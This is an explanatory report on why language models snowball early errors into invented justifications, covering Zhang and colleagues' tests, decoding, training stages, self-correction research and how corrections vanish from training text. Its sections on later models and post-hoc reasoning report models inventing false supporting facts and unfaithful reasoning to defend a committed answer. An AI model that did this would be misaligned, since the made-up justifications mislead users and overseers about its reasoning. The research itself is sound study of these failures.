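# Why language models defend early errors, and how edited training text may teach them to

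## What does it mean for an error to snowball?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state things that are false. Often the false statement does not stand alone. The model goes on to explain it, and the explanation contains further false statements that the same model would reject if someone asked about them separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave this pattern its name. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a false statement that a model presents as fact.)

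In their leading example, from the spring of 2023, the researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, whether 9677 is prime. It is, because no whole number except 1 and 9677 divides it. GPT-4 said it was not prime and offered the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. The mistake is visible without multiplying, since every multiple of 745 ends in 0 or 5. Yet when the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said it is not.

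So the original answer contains two errors, and only the second is snowballed. "9677 is not prime" is an ordinary mistake. "13 × 745 = 9677" is a false claim that the model made to support the first and would not otherwise have made. We can't test that last condition directly, because nobody can rerun the same answer with only the first mistake removed. The new conversation tests it indirectly. If GPT-4 had repeated there that 13 divides 9677, ignorance would have been the more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues found such a case when GPT-4 named Willis Smith as a North Carolina senator who had studied at Dartmouth College, which he never attended. It gave Dartmouth as his college again in a new conversation, so they do not count the error as snowballing.

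### One token at a time

To see how an answer like the one about 9677 comes about, it helps to know how a model writes. The unit is the token, a word or a piece of one. Given the question, the model computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The program running it picks one, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in to get probabilities for the next position. This goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end. For a question x and an answer of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

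P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Models that write this way are called autoregressive. A setting determines how the program picks each token. Zhang and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a number called the temperature controlling how often less likely ones are picked.

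Once the model picks a token, every later factor is conditioned on it. In the prime-number answer, the first token was the one that mattered, because GPT-4 nearly always opened its replies to such questions with "Yes" or "No". Deciding whether a number is prime takes a series of steps, but the model had only one step in which to produce that token. Zhang and colleagues argue, based on theoretical work about the transformer (the type of network that nearly all language models use), that one step is not enough for large enough numbers. The model's "Yes" or "No" was therefore closer to a guess than to a calculation, and it produced the reasons afterward.

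When GPT-4 began listing factors, its input already included its own statement that 9677 is not prime. Text that says a number is not prime and starts to list its factors nearly always goes on to give some. The input in the new conversation included neither the statement nor the start of the list. The two replies about 13 therefore came from probabilities conditioned on different text, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that such replies agree.

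*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says the main structural weakness of autoregressive writing is that the model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of the reasoning. The paper describes generation after a bad enough error as "forced" to continue from a biased beginning. This is true only in the sense that the model must take the false claim as input for every later token. The model can still contradict the claim whenever it gives the correction a high enough probability, as in "No, 9677 is not prime. Sorry, that was wrong, it is."

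Diffusion language models work differently. They fill in a whole block of text over several passes and can change any position until the text stabilizes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one such model that was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told to state the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth pass, its leading candidate for the answer was 9. Over the next three passes, it completed the reasoning further down and changed the answer above it to 8, which is correct if 400 itself is excluded. Even this model sometimes settled on an answer before its reasoning had converged, but it could change text it had already written, which GPT-4 could not. The models in the rest of this account are autoregressive unless the text says otherwise.

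### Where the probabilities come from

A model's probabilities are the product of training, which comes in stages.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The network reads an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and at each position training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not answer questions. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about the later stages, that it "continues you." Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well carry on with "What is the capital of Germany?", because in its training text one quiz question tends to follow another.

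Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines post-training as all training that follows the large-scale stage on mainly web text. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect instructions paired with good answers and train the model to give each token in those answers a higher probability. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, and only the text differs. This stage makes a model reply instead of continuing the quiz. It may also have taught GPT-4 to answer before explaining, since Zhang and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuned models learn the order in which people normally reply to yes-or-no questions.

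The next stage is training on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the classic method, a second network learns to predict those choices, and the model is then trained to give answers that the second network scores highly. Newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the second network and learn from the pairs directly. Both approaches train the model to give answers people like, which are not always true. GPT-4 had been through this stage in 2023.

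Reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains a model on its own attempts at a task. A program checks the outcome (whether the sum is right, whether the code passes its tests), and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. For contrast, Verma describes a search assistant trained by imitation. Its training examples included hundreds in which a person found the first results poor and searched again. After fine-tuning, when given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned what searching looks like but not when a second search is worthwhile. According to *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), supervised fine-tuning maximises the probability of an expert's reasoning and answer, while this kind of reinforcement learning strengthens any reasoning that ends in a correct answer. It can therefore strengthen reasoning that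 goes wrong in the middle and recovers.

A reasoning model has learned, mainly at this last stage, to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Asked about 9677, it would try divisors before giving a verdict. It still writes the reasoning one token at a time, so a mistake there is as permanent as a mistake in the answer.

The Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for every stage of Olmo 3, a family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The larger of the two reasoning models took about 56 days to train, including about 47 for the base model. Between pretraining and post-training, the team added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.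 A recent base model may therefore have seen a good deal of text that no web page contains, which matters when someone cites a base model as proof of what web text alone can teach.

The largest developers disclose less, but their training follows the same broad order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes pretraining, then post-training to make the model an assistant.

### Noticing, retracting, backtracking, correcting

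After opening with the same wrong "No", GPT-4 could have done better in several ways. Research papers often call them all self-correction.

The model might notice the error, in the sense that something in its internal computation marks the claim as false. This may leave no trace in the text. GPT-4 could tell that the claim about 13 was false when asked about it in a new conversation, but that doesn't prove that anything in the network marked the claim as false while the model was writing it.

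The model might admit the error, for example by writing "Sorry, 13 × 745 is 9685, so that was wrong." *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) calls this a retraction, defined as a model's immediate acknowledgement that its answer is incorrect or does not meet the request, whether or not a correct answer follows. If GPT-4 had apologised for 13 × 745 and then given another wrong answer, such as 7 × 1382, which is 9674, the apology would still have been a retraction.

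It would also have been backtracking, which means abandoning one line of reasoning and starting another. Backtracking is easy to confuse with checking, but a check can pass and leave the line of reasoning unchanged. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training a reasoning model, labels comparing a result with a known condition as verification, and only the change of course that may follow as backtracking.

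A model can also backtrack without writing that an attempt failed. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For a while the model wrote remarks about its failed attempts, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it stopped writing them and simply tried one combination after another until something worked. A researcher who counted such remarks would conclude that backtracking had faded, even though the model was still abandoning failed attempts.

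In this report, self-correction means that a model reaches the right answer after making an error of its own, whether or not it retracts the error. If GPT-4 had opened with "No", worked through the possible divisors and ended with "so 9677 is prime", its answer would have contradicted itself but still counted as self-correction.

Experiments also show that a model can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that the models of that time struggled to locate a mistake in a chain of reasoning, even a glaring one, but did much better on the task once the researchers told them where it was. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 detected 82%, yet both corrected errors at more than one and a half times the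 rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. Correction in those tests therefore doesn't depend only on the ability to report that something is wrong, and a high "self-correction" score doesn't establish whether a model would have admitted the 13 × 745 error.

### The remedy that models seldom used

A person who writes "9677 is not prime" because they think it equals 13 × 745, then multiplies and gets 9685, can delete the sentence before anyone reads it. An autoregressive model can only add to what it has written, so if its answer contains a false statement, the only correction a reader can see is a later statement that retracts it.

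A model can retract a wrong answer in perhaps a dozen tokens. Zhang and colleagues hold that models ought to do so, and they report that GPT-4 did "in a limited number of cases". Yang and Jia later measured how often models retract. They tested three small chat models on their own wrong answers, and kept only those that each model contradicted when asked about the facts separately. Retraction rates ranged from 1.5% to about 25%. When the models did retract an answer, it was wrong in at least 77% of cases and, for one model, in 99%, so carelessness about when to retract does not seem to explain the low rates.

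Yang and Jia left reasoning models out of their study, noting that those models often retract what they have said, with phrases like "Wait, no, that's not right". Reasoning models write the same way GPT-4 did in 2023, one token at a time and without being able to delete anything. This explains why a model has to retract an error to correct it, but not why retractions were so rare. The explanation for that has to lie in what training had made probable. An obvious candidate is the pretraining text, most of it by writers who had removed their mistakes before anyone else read it.

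## Do models defend claims they can recognise as false?

The 9677 example comes from the first systematic test of snowballing. Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on them in April and May 2023. They later tested LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta.

One set asks whether a number is prime. All 500 numbers are primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always yes. Another asks whether any US senator represented a given state and had a given college as alma mater. The researchers removed every pair of state and college that matched a real senator, so the right answer is always no. The remaining set lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether some series of flights leads from one city to another. The right answer is always no, but the starting city always has departing flights and the destination always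 has arriving ones, so checking either city alone isn't enough to find the answer.

All the questions in a set had the same right answer, which made mistakes easy to check. A model that wrongly says a number is not prime will usually give factors, and a model that wrongly says a route exists will list its flights. The models offered a justification for every wrong answer.

### Why one step is not enough

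The argument that a model cannot answer these questions in one step is partly mathematical. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, however long the input is. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this limits a single step to a class of problems called TC⁰, roughly those a machine can solve in a fixed number of rounds of parallel work. Checking whether a route connects two cities lies outside that class, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The case for primes is weaker, because primality testing could belong to TC⁰ only if some method for it needs very little memory, and nobody knows whether such a method exists.

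The proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't establish that a five-digit number or a map of 14 cities is already too much for GPT-4. It also doesn't cover the senator questions, where the difficulty is going through a state's senators and recalling where each one studied. The models' behaviour is better evidence that they were guessing. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" in 96% of cases and GPT-3.5's in 98%, LLaMA-2 often gave an answer within the first few tokens, and most of those answers were wrong.

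### What the two-stage test found

In the second stage, the researchers checked every wrong answer as they had for 9677. They asked the same model about the answer's supporting claim in a new conversation, and counted the claim as snowballed if the model rejected it. They repeated the whole experiment on the OpenAI models in March 2024 because OpenAI had kept updating them.

In this table of results from Zhang and colleagues, the first number in each cell is the percentage of questions the model got wrong. The second is the percentage of those wrong answers whose supporting claim the model then rejected.

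| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | 82 / 97 | 68 / 37 | 31 / 69 | 60 / 67 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 88 / 94 | 75 / 93 | 87 / 74 | 83 / 87 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 97 / 97 | 50 / 87 | 53 / 97 | 67 / 94 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 97 / 96 | 95 / 99 | 74 / 77 | 89 / 91 |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76 / 93 | 99 / 97 | 53 / 90 | 76 / 93 |

The averages hide a good deal. In 2023, GPT-3.5 rejected only 37% of its false factorisations, so most of them do not count as snowballed at all. A year later it rejected 99%. (The published counts contain two slips, both in GPT-3.5's results for senators. The 69% stands beside a count of 98 out of 153, which is 64%, and the 2024 figure divides by 471 errors where another table gives 371.)

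GPT-4's average error rate of 83% is also worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A model can do that badly on yes-or-no questions only if it tends to give one answer, and in each of these sets the other answer was always right. The error rates therefore reflect which answer a model tended to give at least as much as how hard the questions were. Between 2023 and 2024, GPT-4's error rate fell from 87% to 53% on senators and rose from 75% to 99% on primes, which looks more like a change in its usual answer than a change in ability.

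### What the researchers tried against it

Raising the temperature makes the model sometimes pick a less likely first word, but it made almost no difference here. GPT-4 was still wrong 82% of the time at a temperature of 0.9. The correct answer had a better chance in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), which reports on 18 models answering short questions. In 16% to 47% of their false answers, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 when it committed to the wrong one. This share rose with the size of the model.

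Beam search extends several partial answers at once and picks the one that is most probable as a whole. If false factors were improbable enough, the search should have dropped answers that began with a wrong "No" as the text grew longer. Zhang and colleagues could test this only on LLaMA-2, with ten partial answers at a time. Its error rate fell from 50% to 35% on primes and rose from 53% to 73% on senators, while its average across all the tests stayed at 67%. On senators, at least, a wrong "Yes" followed by invented support was often the most probable text the search found.

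Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question worked much better for the OpenAI models. GPT-4's average error rate dropped from 83% to 4% and GPT-3.5's from 60% to 9%, and neither made any mistakes on senators. LLaMA-2's average stayed at 67%, and it got worse on primes. Errors could also snowball within the reasoning. In one answer about flights, GPT-3.5 wrote that a city had three departing flights when it had two, then named a third that did not exist. GPT-4 still rejected about 95% of the false claims behind its few remaining errors.

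Part of the improvement on primes may have been a switch from one guess to the other. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, reused the 500 primes and told the models to think step by step. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 got 97.6% of them right in its March 2023 version and 2.4% in its June version. A blog post, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, then tested both versions on 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. The March version called nearly all of those prime too, so it would score very well on a set containing only primes. Its answers often listed the possible divisors and then stated that none of them worked, without doing any of the divisions. The June version called nearly everything composite.

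Zhang and colleagues also made harder versions of their questions by combining three into one, such as "Are any of the following numbers not prime: 2171, 2843, 1289?" Even with the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 was wrong on 57% of these and GPT-3.5 on 60%. Having three chances to make a mistake explains only some of the increase. If GPT-4 had erred independently on each number at its earlier rate of 7.4%, it would have got about 21% of the prime-number triples wrong, but it got 70% wrong. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models were again committing to an answer too early. The numbers in this set were all supposed to be prime, but 2171 is 13 × 167, so either the example was only an illustration or at least one question in the set has the wrong answer attached.

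### When answering first does harm

The benefit of reasoning first suggests that the order of reasoning and conclusion matters, and later work mostly supports this. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a prompt that improved a model's reasoning on a car wash puzzle. The improvement disappeared when other instructions made the model state its conclusion first.

But committing early isn't always harmful. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports the opposite result for models that had to pick the right statement about an image. When a 7-billion-parameter model had to answer before explaining, 39 of its 500 choices changed, fixing 29 errors and introducing eight. When the models reasoned first, their reasoning could lead them to a wrong option. This fits the one-step argument fairly well, because judging a picture may not need the chain of steps needed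 to test whether a number is prime.

A wrong first word doesn't always lead to false support. Chen and colleagues found that the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 tended to open with "No" when they asked whether a prime number was prime. In their example, it then reasoned correctly, with the "No" still in its input, and concluded that 17077 is prime. So commitment makes false support more likely, but how often it happens depends on the model and the prompt.

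### Recognising a claim is not the same as defending it

A model defends a claim it can recognise as false when it could tell that the claim was false and its earlier answer led it to write the claim anyway. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could tell, but only hypothesised that models write such claims to stay consistent with what they have already written. They conjecture that this habit comes partly from training on text without its revision history.

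Even the evidence for the first part is weak for primes. A prime has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the right answer to every question about a proposed factor was "No". A model that said "No" to every question about a number would get all 500 primes wrong and then appear to recognise all its false factorisations. In March 2024, both OpenAI models came close to that pattern. GPT-4 was wrong on 99% of the primes and rejected 97% of its own factors. The share of its own factors that GPT-3.5 rejected rose from 37% to 99% while its error rate on primes rose from 68% to 95%, as one would expect if it had become more likely to say "No". Asking about true factors of other numbers as well could rule this out, but Zhang and colleagues give no figure for how often the models rejected true claims.

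This objection is weaker for the flight and senator questions. The models first answered these with a wrong "Yes", so a general readiness to say "No" cannot explain both replies. In the published examples, GPT-4 also answered "Yes" in the new conversation when that was correct, for instance when asked whether John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire.

Models also contradict themselves when they have no error to defend. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, note that ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 and then labelled "7+8=15" false. They had models produce answers and then judge them, and varied which verdict would be consistent so that a model could not score well by always giving the same one. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent with its answers 76% of the time. Ordinary inconsistency must therefore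 explain some of the disagreement in the snowballing test. It is unlikely to explain most of it, since GPT-4 rejected 87% of its supporting claims in that test and was inconsistent only 24% of the time in this one, although the tasks were different.

A harder problem is that the checking question is easier than the original. To write a route, the model has to put some city after "City K to". In the new conversation, it only has to check whether one named flight is in a list of 12. The model may not have checked the list while writing the route, in which case it did not knowingly defend a false claim.

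Yang and Jia asked open questions so that a habit of answering "No" could not produce the right reply. For example, after a model had named Hillary Clinton as a politician from New York City, they asked it where she was born. The models still retracted few of their wrong answers, but their internal signals suggested that they mostly treated those answers as true when they gave them. This makes it more likely that the models failed to check their claims than that they knowingly defended false ones, at least for short factual answers.

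How the researchers extracted the claims also matters. For the senators, they took only the name from the model's answer and then asked standard questions about that person. GPT-4 had written that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. When asked in a new conversation whether his alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania, it answered no, it was Bowdoin. Zhang and colleagues present this as a snowballed claim, yet the two replies agree about Bowdoin, and the checking question never mentioned the law school. They warn that their extraction methods might not work on other models. For the primes, they checked 30 extractions by hand and found no mistakes. For the flights, they extracted the claims by hand and the model was given the flight list both times, so I don't expect missing knowledge or bad extraction to explain much there.

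*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes an open model that was asked whether 10463 is prime and had to answer yes or no first. The number is prime, but the model said "No" and offered the factors 103 × 101, which multiply to 10403. It kept producing 103 as a factor when the same digits appeared in unrelated text, including a made-up telephone number, so the digits seem to have prompted that factor regardless of what the model was trying to justify. This is compatible with the consistency account, because the model may have offered factors to support its "No" while the digits determined which factors it offered.

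A more direct test would change a model's answer without changing its knowledge, then examine the reasons it gives. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) came close to this with five small models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. On most of their tasks, they could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. They then pushed that activity towards the wrong answer as the model wrote. The models changed their answers far more often than under an equally strong push in a random direction, and they frequently invented facts to support the new answers. One model had been about to reason correctly about a sentence on sport, but under the push it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

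This is the best evidence that a commitment can produce false support, but Cox and colleagues kept up the push at every token, so it may have distorted the invented facts directly as well as through the answer. The experiment also shows that a model may already have settled on an answer even when it writes its reasoning first. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped the models most, the early signal predicted the answer least well.

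### Later models

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) put all three original question sets to 14 models, the newest from the Llama 3 family. Their prompt for the prime-number questions told the model to answer yes or no before giving any factors. They counted a wrong first answer as a hallucination and did not ask about the supporting claims separately, so their work repeats only the first half of the test. They also found that the training data often contained the correct information about senators' education, which makes ignorance a less likely cause of those errors.

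Related behaviour appears in newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that some of the 15 frontier models it covers changed their arguments between two questions to justify answering "No" to both. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and grew more confident. *PHRBench* (2026) reports that when experimenters supply the false premise, models up to GPT-5.2 seldom both correct it and reach the right answer.

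Zhang and colleagues had also expected snowballing in long, open-ended answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for it in Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, using Claude and web searches to check each claim. In answers that mixed true and false claims, the smallest model's next claim was false about 80% of the time after a false claim and 74% of the time after a true one, a ratio of 1.08. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were about 50% and 29%, a ratio of 1.71. The larger model was more accurate in both situations, but the improvement was smaller after a false claim. False claims may also follow one another because part of an answer deals with a more obscure matter than the rest. Chakrabarti did not test whether the models could reject the later claims in a new conversation.

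Nobody appears to have published results from the full two-stage test on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. Such a model should answer the original questions easily if it reasons first. Checking whether a number below 20,000 is prime takes at most 34 divisions, and a map of 12 flights is short enough to search completely. GPT-4 failed when it had to give its verdict before explaining it, and that case is untested on the newer models.

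## How much self-correction is left in the text models learn from?

Zhang and colleagues only conjectured that models learn to defend errors from text that lacks its revision history. For this to be true, people must correct many errors as they write but leave few of those corrections visible in what they publish. Psychologists have studied self-correction for decades, first in speech and later in typing, but much less is known about how much of it remains in published text.

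### What people do when they cannot delete

Speech is the closest human counterpart to autoregressive writing, because a speaker, like a model, cannot take back a word. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed recordings of 53 Dutch-speaking adults who described patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. In 2,809 descriptions, they interrupted and repaired their own speech 959 times, or about once in every three descriptions. Individual speakers made between 1 and 49 repairs.

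A typical repair, in translation, is "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black". The speaker breaks off, says something like "sorry", "no" or "uh", and gives the new version. Correction markers such as "Wait" do much the same job in the output of reasoning models. Levelt found that the marker and the first word of the new version almost always gave a listener enough information to tell how the repair fitted the original sentence.

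Only 42% of the repairs corrected an error. Another 30% changed wording that was acceptable but not ideal, as when "a blue spot" became "a blue disc", and 25% were hesitations or repetitions that changed nothing. If only error corrections count as retractions, there was about one for every seven descriptions.

Levelt also counted the errors that speakers didn't correct, which is possible only when someone knows what the right words would have been. He checked every colour name against the pattern and found that speakers had corrected 218 wrong ones, or about 46%, and left 254 uncorrected. The correction rate was about 15% for some errors in the middle of a phrase and 57% for errors at the end of one, which Levelt takes as a sign that people listen to themselves more closely as a phrase ends. He treats the 46% as the chance of detecting an error, but the true chance could be higher, because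 a speaker may notice a wrong colour and not correct it.

The chat models that Yang and Jia tested retracted at most about a quarter of their wrong answers. The comparison with human speakers is rough, because saying "red" for "black" is usually a slip of the tongue, while a model that names the wrong politician may have treated the answer as true when it gave it. Still, the speakers retracted a good share of their errors without being able to delete anything, which is further evidence that something other than the inability to delete makes retraction rare in models.

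In 71% of the repairs that corrected an error, the speakers stopped during the wrong word or immediately after it. A speaker who stops at "red" has not yet described anything that depends on the dot being red. GPT-4, by contrast, wrote that 9677 was not prime and went straight on to give factors.

Repairs are common outside the laboratory too. *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* reports 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show, an average of 25 each. Many callers began the correction sooner after breaking off than any existing theory predicted, which suggests they had planned it while still talking.

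### What writers remove

Keystroke logs record how writers use the delete key. *A glimpse of mobile text entry errors* (Komninos and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier study of phone typing in which backspaces made up 8.9% of all keystrokes. If each backspace removes one character and every other key adds one, the typists deleted about a tenth of what they typed.

Much of that must be mistyped letters. *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing* distinguishes these three activities. People drafting type fairly fluently but backspace a good deal, which the paper attributes to false starts and revision within the sentence. People editing type very little. They pause for a long time, then jump to another place in the text and change something. The finished text shows no trace of the changes made during either activity.

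The largest collection of keystroke logs is probably KLiCKe, which Tian and colleagues built from 4,992 argumentative essays written online in 2022. The writers had half an hour and made 3,365 keystrokes on average. In a sample of 400 essays, writers of the better essays deleted a smaller proportion of what they produced and inserted more. Tian and colleagues suggest that many deletions fix spelling or grammar where the writer is typing, whereas insertions are more likely to change the meaning. If so, the amount of text writers delete is a poor guide to how many false statements they remove.

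The number of withdrawn claims matters more for the conjecture than the number of backspaces, since many backspaces only fix typos such as "teh". The KLiCKe logs record every change to the text, so a researcher could reconstruct the deleted sentences and count how many made a claim that the final essay contradicts. Half-hour essays would probably give a low count, since Tian and colleagues note that people go back over their text more when they have no strict time limit.

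Scientific papers go through heavy revision, and the biologist Peter Medawar complained about the result in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964). Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, date the talk to 1963. Medawar argued that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, though he did not accuse scientists of misreporting facts. An experimenter starts with a guess, derives predictions from it, and drops or changes the guess if the predictions fail. The standard paper presents the results first, as if the experimenter had no expectations, and only then discusses what they might mean.

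Medawar argued this from experience and called it a hypothesis for later speakers to test. His argument supports the conjecture only indirectly. He wanted scientists to admit where their hypotheses came from and to put the discussion at the beginning, and a paper could do both and still leave out every calculation that went wrong. But a format that leaves out the guess that began the work probably also leaves out the guesses that failed, so papers written in it would give a model few examples of a researcher changing course.

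### Where retractions survive

Some kinds of text keep their corrections, but a model can learn to follow an error with a retraction only from documents that contain both, in that order. If a page contains only the corrected version, a model can learn the fact from it but not how to correct an error.

The table shows how several kinds of text normally handle corrections. The examples are invented.

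| Kind of text | Typical correction | Is the error in the same document? |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | "EDIT: I dropped a minus sign in line two" | Only if the writer leaves the old wording in place |
| Verbatim transcript | "in March, sorry, in May" | Yes, a few words earlier |
| Online news article | "An earlier version of this article gave the wrong year" | Usually only as a description in the note |
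| Journal erratum | "In equation 4, the sign should be negative" | No, the journal publishes it separately |
| Proof attempt on a question-and-answer site | "Your third step divides by zero" | Yes, but usually in another person's post |
| Code commit | "Fix off-by-one error in loop" | Yes in the record of the change, no in the finished file |
| Wikipedia revision history | "Corrected date of birth" | No, each revision is a separate version of the page |

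Forum users write "EDIT" because an unmarked change can make the replies below it confusing. Many of them fix the mistake before adding the note, so the post contains a correct calculation followed by an apology for an error that is no longer there. A model would need to learn from text in which the mistake comes first and the correction follows, and the edited post no longer has that order. Newspapers do much the same when they replace a wrong date and mention the old one at the end of the article.

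Transcripts come closest to what Levelt recorded, but transcribers often tidy them before they reach the web. Hansard, the official report of debates in the British Parliament, leaves out repetitions and corrects obvious mistakes. Commercial transcribers offer a "clean verbatim" service that removes false starts.

Question-and-answer sites preserve many errors in full. Mathematics Stack Exchange has a tag for people who want their proofs checked, and a typical page has a flawed proof followed by an explanation of the flaw. The error comes before the correction, as it does in self-correction, but a different person makes the correction. Such pages give a model plenty of practice at correcting somebody else. They show people retracting their own claims only when the asker returns to write something like "Oh, I see, I forgot the case n = 0."

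A code commit records one change to a program, and it can contain the faulty line, a message explaining the problem and the repaired line. Most code in training data comes as finished files, which include none of this. The developers of StarCoder, a code model released in 2023, added commits to its training data, placing each message between the old code and the new. Wikipedia's revision histories preserve far more corrections, in principle nearly every one made to an article. But developers usually train on the download that contains only the current version of each page.

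### What happens when pages become a corpus

Turning web pages into training text may remove a correction even when it stands next to its error. Suppose someone writes "9677 is not prime" on a forum, realises the mistake and strikes out the word "not". A program that extracts plain text keeps the struck-out word but drops the line through it, so the corpus contains the false claim and no sign that anyone withdrew it. Some extraction tools produce a format that can mark struck-out words, so the loss depends on the tool. It is well documented that plain text cannot carry this formatting, but any estimate of how many retractions disappear this way would be conjecture.

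Extraction tools may also discard the comments under an article as clutter, along with any corrections that readers or the writer posted there.

Crawling also separates errors from their corrections. Common Crawl, the non-profit archive behind many web corpora, saves a page as it is on the day of the visit. If the crawler returns after a correction, the archive has both versions, but as two documents with nothing to show that one replaced the other. Corpus builders then look for near-duplicates and usually delete all but one copy. They may keep the version with the error or the corrected one, but either way the change between them is lost.

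It is not known whether quality filters remove retractions at a higher rate than other text. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI filtered web pages with a classifier that favoured pages resembling a set of reference texts, including books and Wikipedia, and so favoured edited prose. Google's C4 corpus, from 2019, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, which would remove "EDIT: fixed the sign" if the writer left off the full stop. Other filters may favour retractions. The filter for DCLM, a corpus from 2024, was trained partly on popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and forum answers are a likely place for an "EDIT". Anyone with access to both the pages a filter kept and the pages it rejected could check by comparing how often retractions appear in each.

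### What researchers have counted

The most relevant count comes from Gandhi and colleagues, who randomly sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages made for training. They gave a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, examples of backtracking, verification and two other reasoning habits, and used it to count how often each occurred in a document. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even in this material, and the researchers concluded that ordinary pretraining gives models little exposure to either.

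This is good evidence that corrections are rare in mathematical web text. People often get stuck and try again when doing mathematics. Both collections had also already been extracted and filtered, so the sample is close to what a model would receive. But the count doesn't exactly measure retractions. Gandhi and colleagues' example of backtracking is "This approach won't work because...", which a textbook author might write about an approach they never believed in. Their definition concerns changes of approach, so it could also miss a plain factual retraction such as "Sorry, it was 1987". The result also depends on how well Qwen recognised each habit.

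Comparable counts for general web text are hard to find. Searching a corpus for words that often signal self-correction would be easy but unreliable. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compares the reasoning of different models using a list of such words, including "wait", "actually", "instead" and "rather than". The paper warns that the matches are a surface measure, not yet checked against human labels, and should not be treated as a count of real revisions. Matches would be even less reliable on the web, where "wait" appears in recipes and "rather than" in all kinds of writing. Crawls made since reasoning models became popular also contain some of those models' output, so a high count in recent data might reveal little about how people write.

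Levelt measured uncorrected errors as well as corrected ones, so a comparable study of text would have to count false statements that no one retracted as well as retractions. Worked arithmetic would be a sensible place to start, because a program can check it. A page would count as a retraction if the writer stops to fix a wrong line, and as an uncorrected error if the wrong line stays and later lines depend on it.

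### Rare is not absent

Training corpora are so large that they probably include at least some retractions. Olmo 3, for example, was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens. If only one token in 100,000 belonged to a retraction, 59 million of those tokens would, which is nearly five million retractions of a dozen tokens each. That rate is made up for illustration, but a rate one hundred times lower would still leave about 49,000 retractions.

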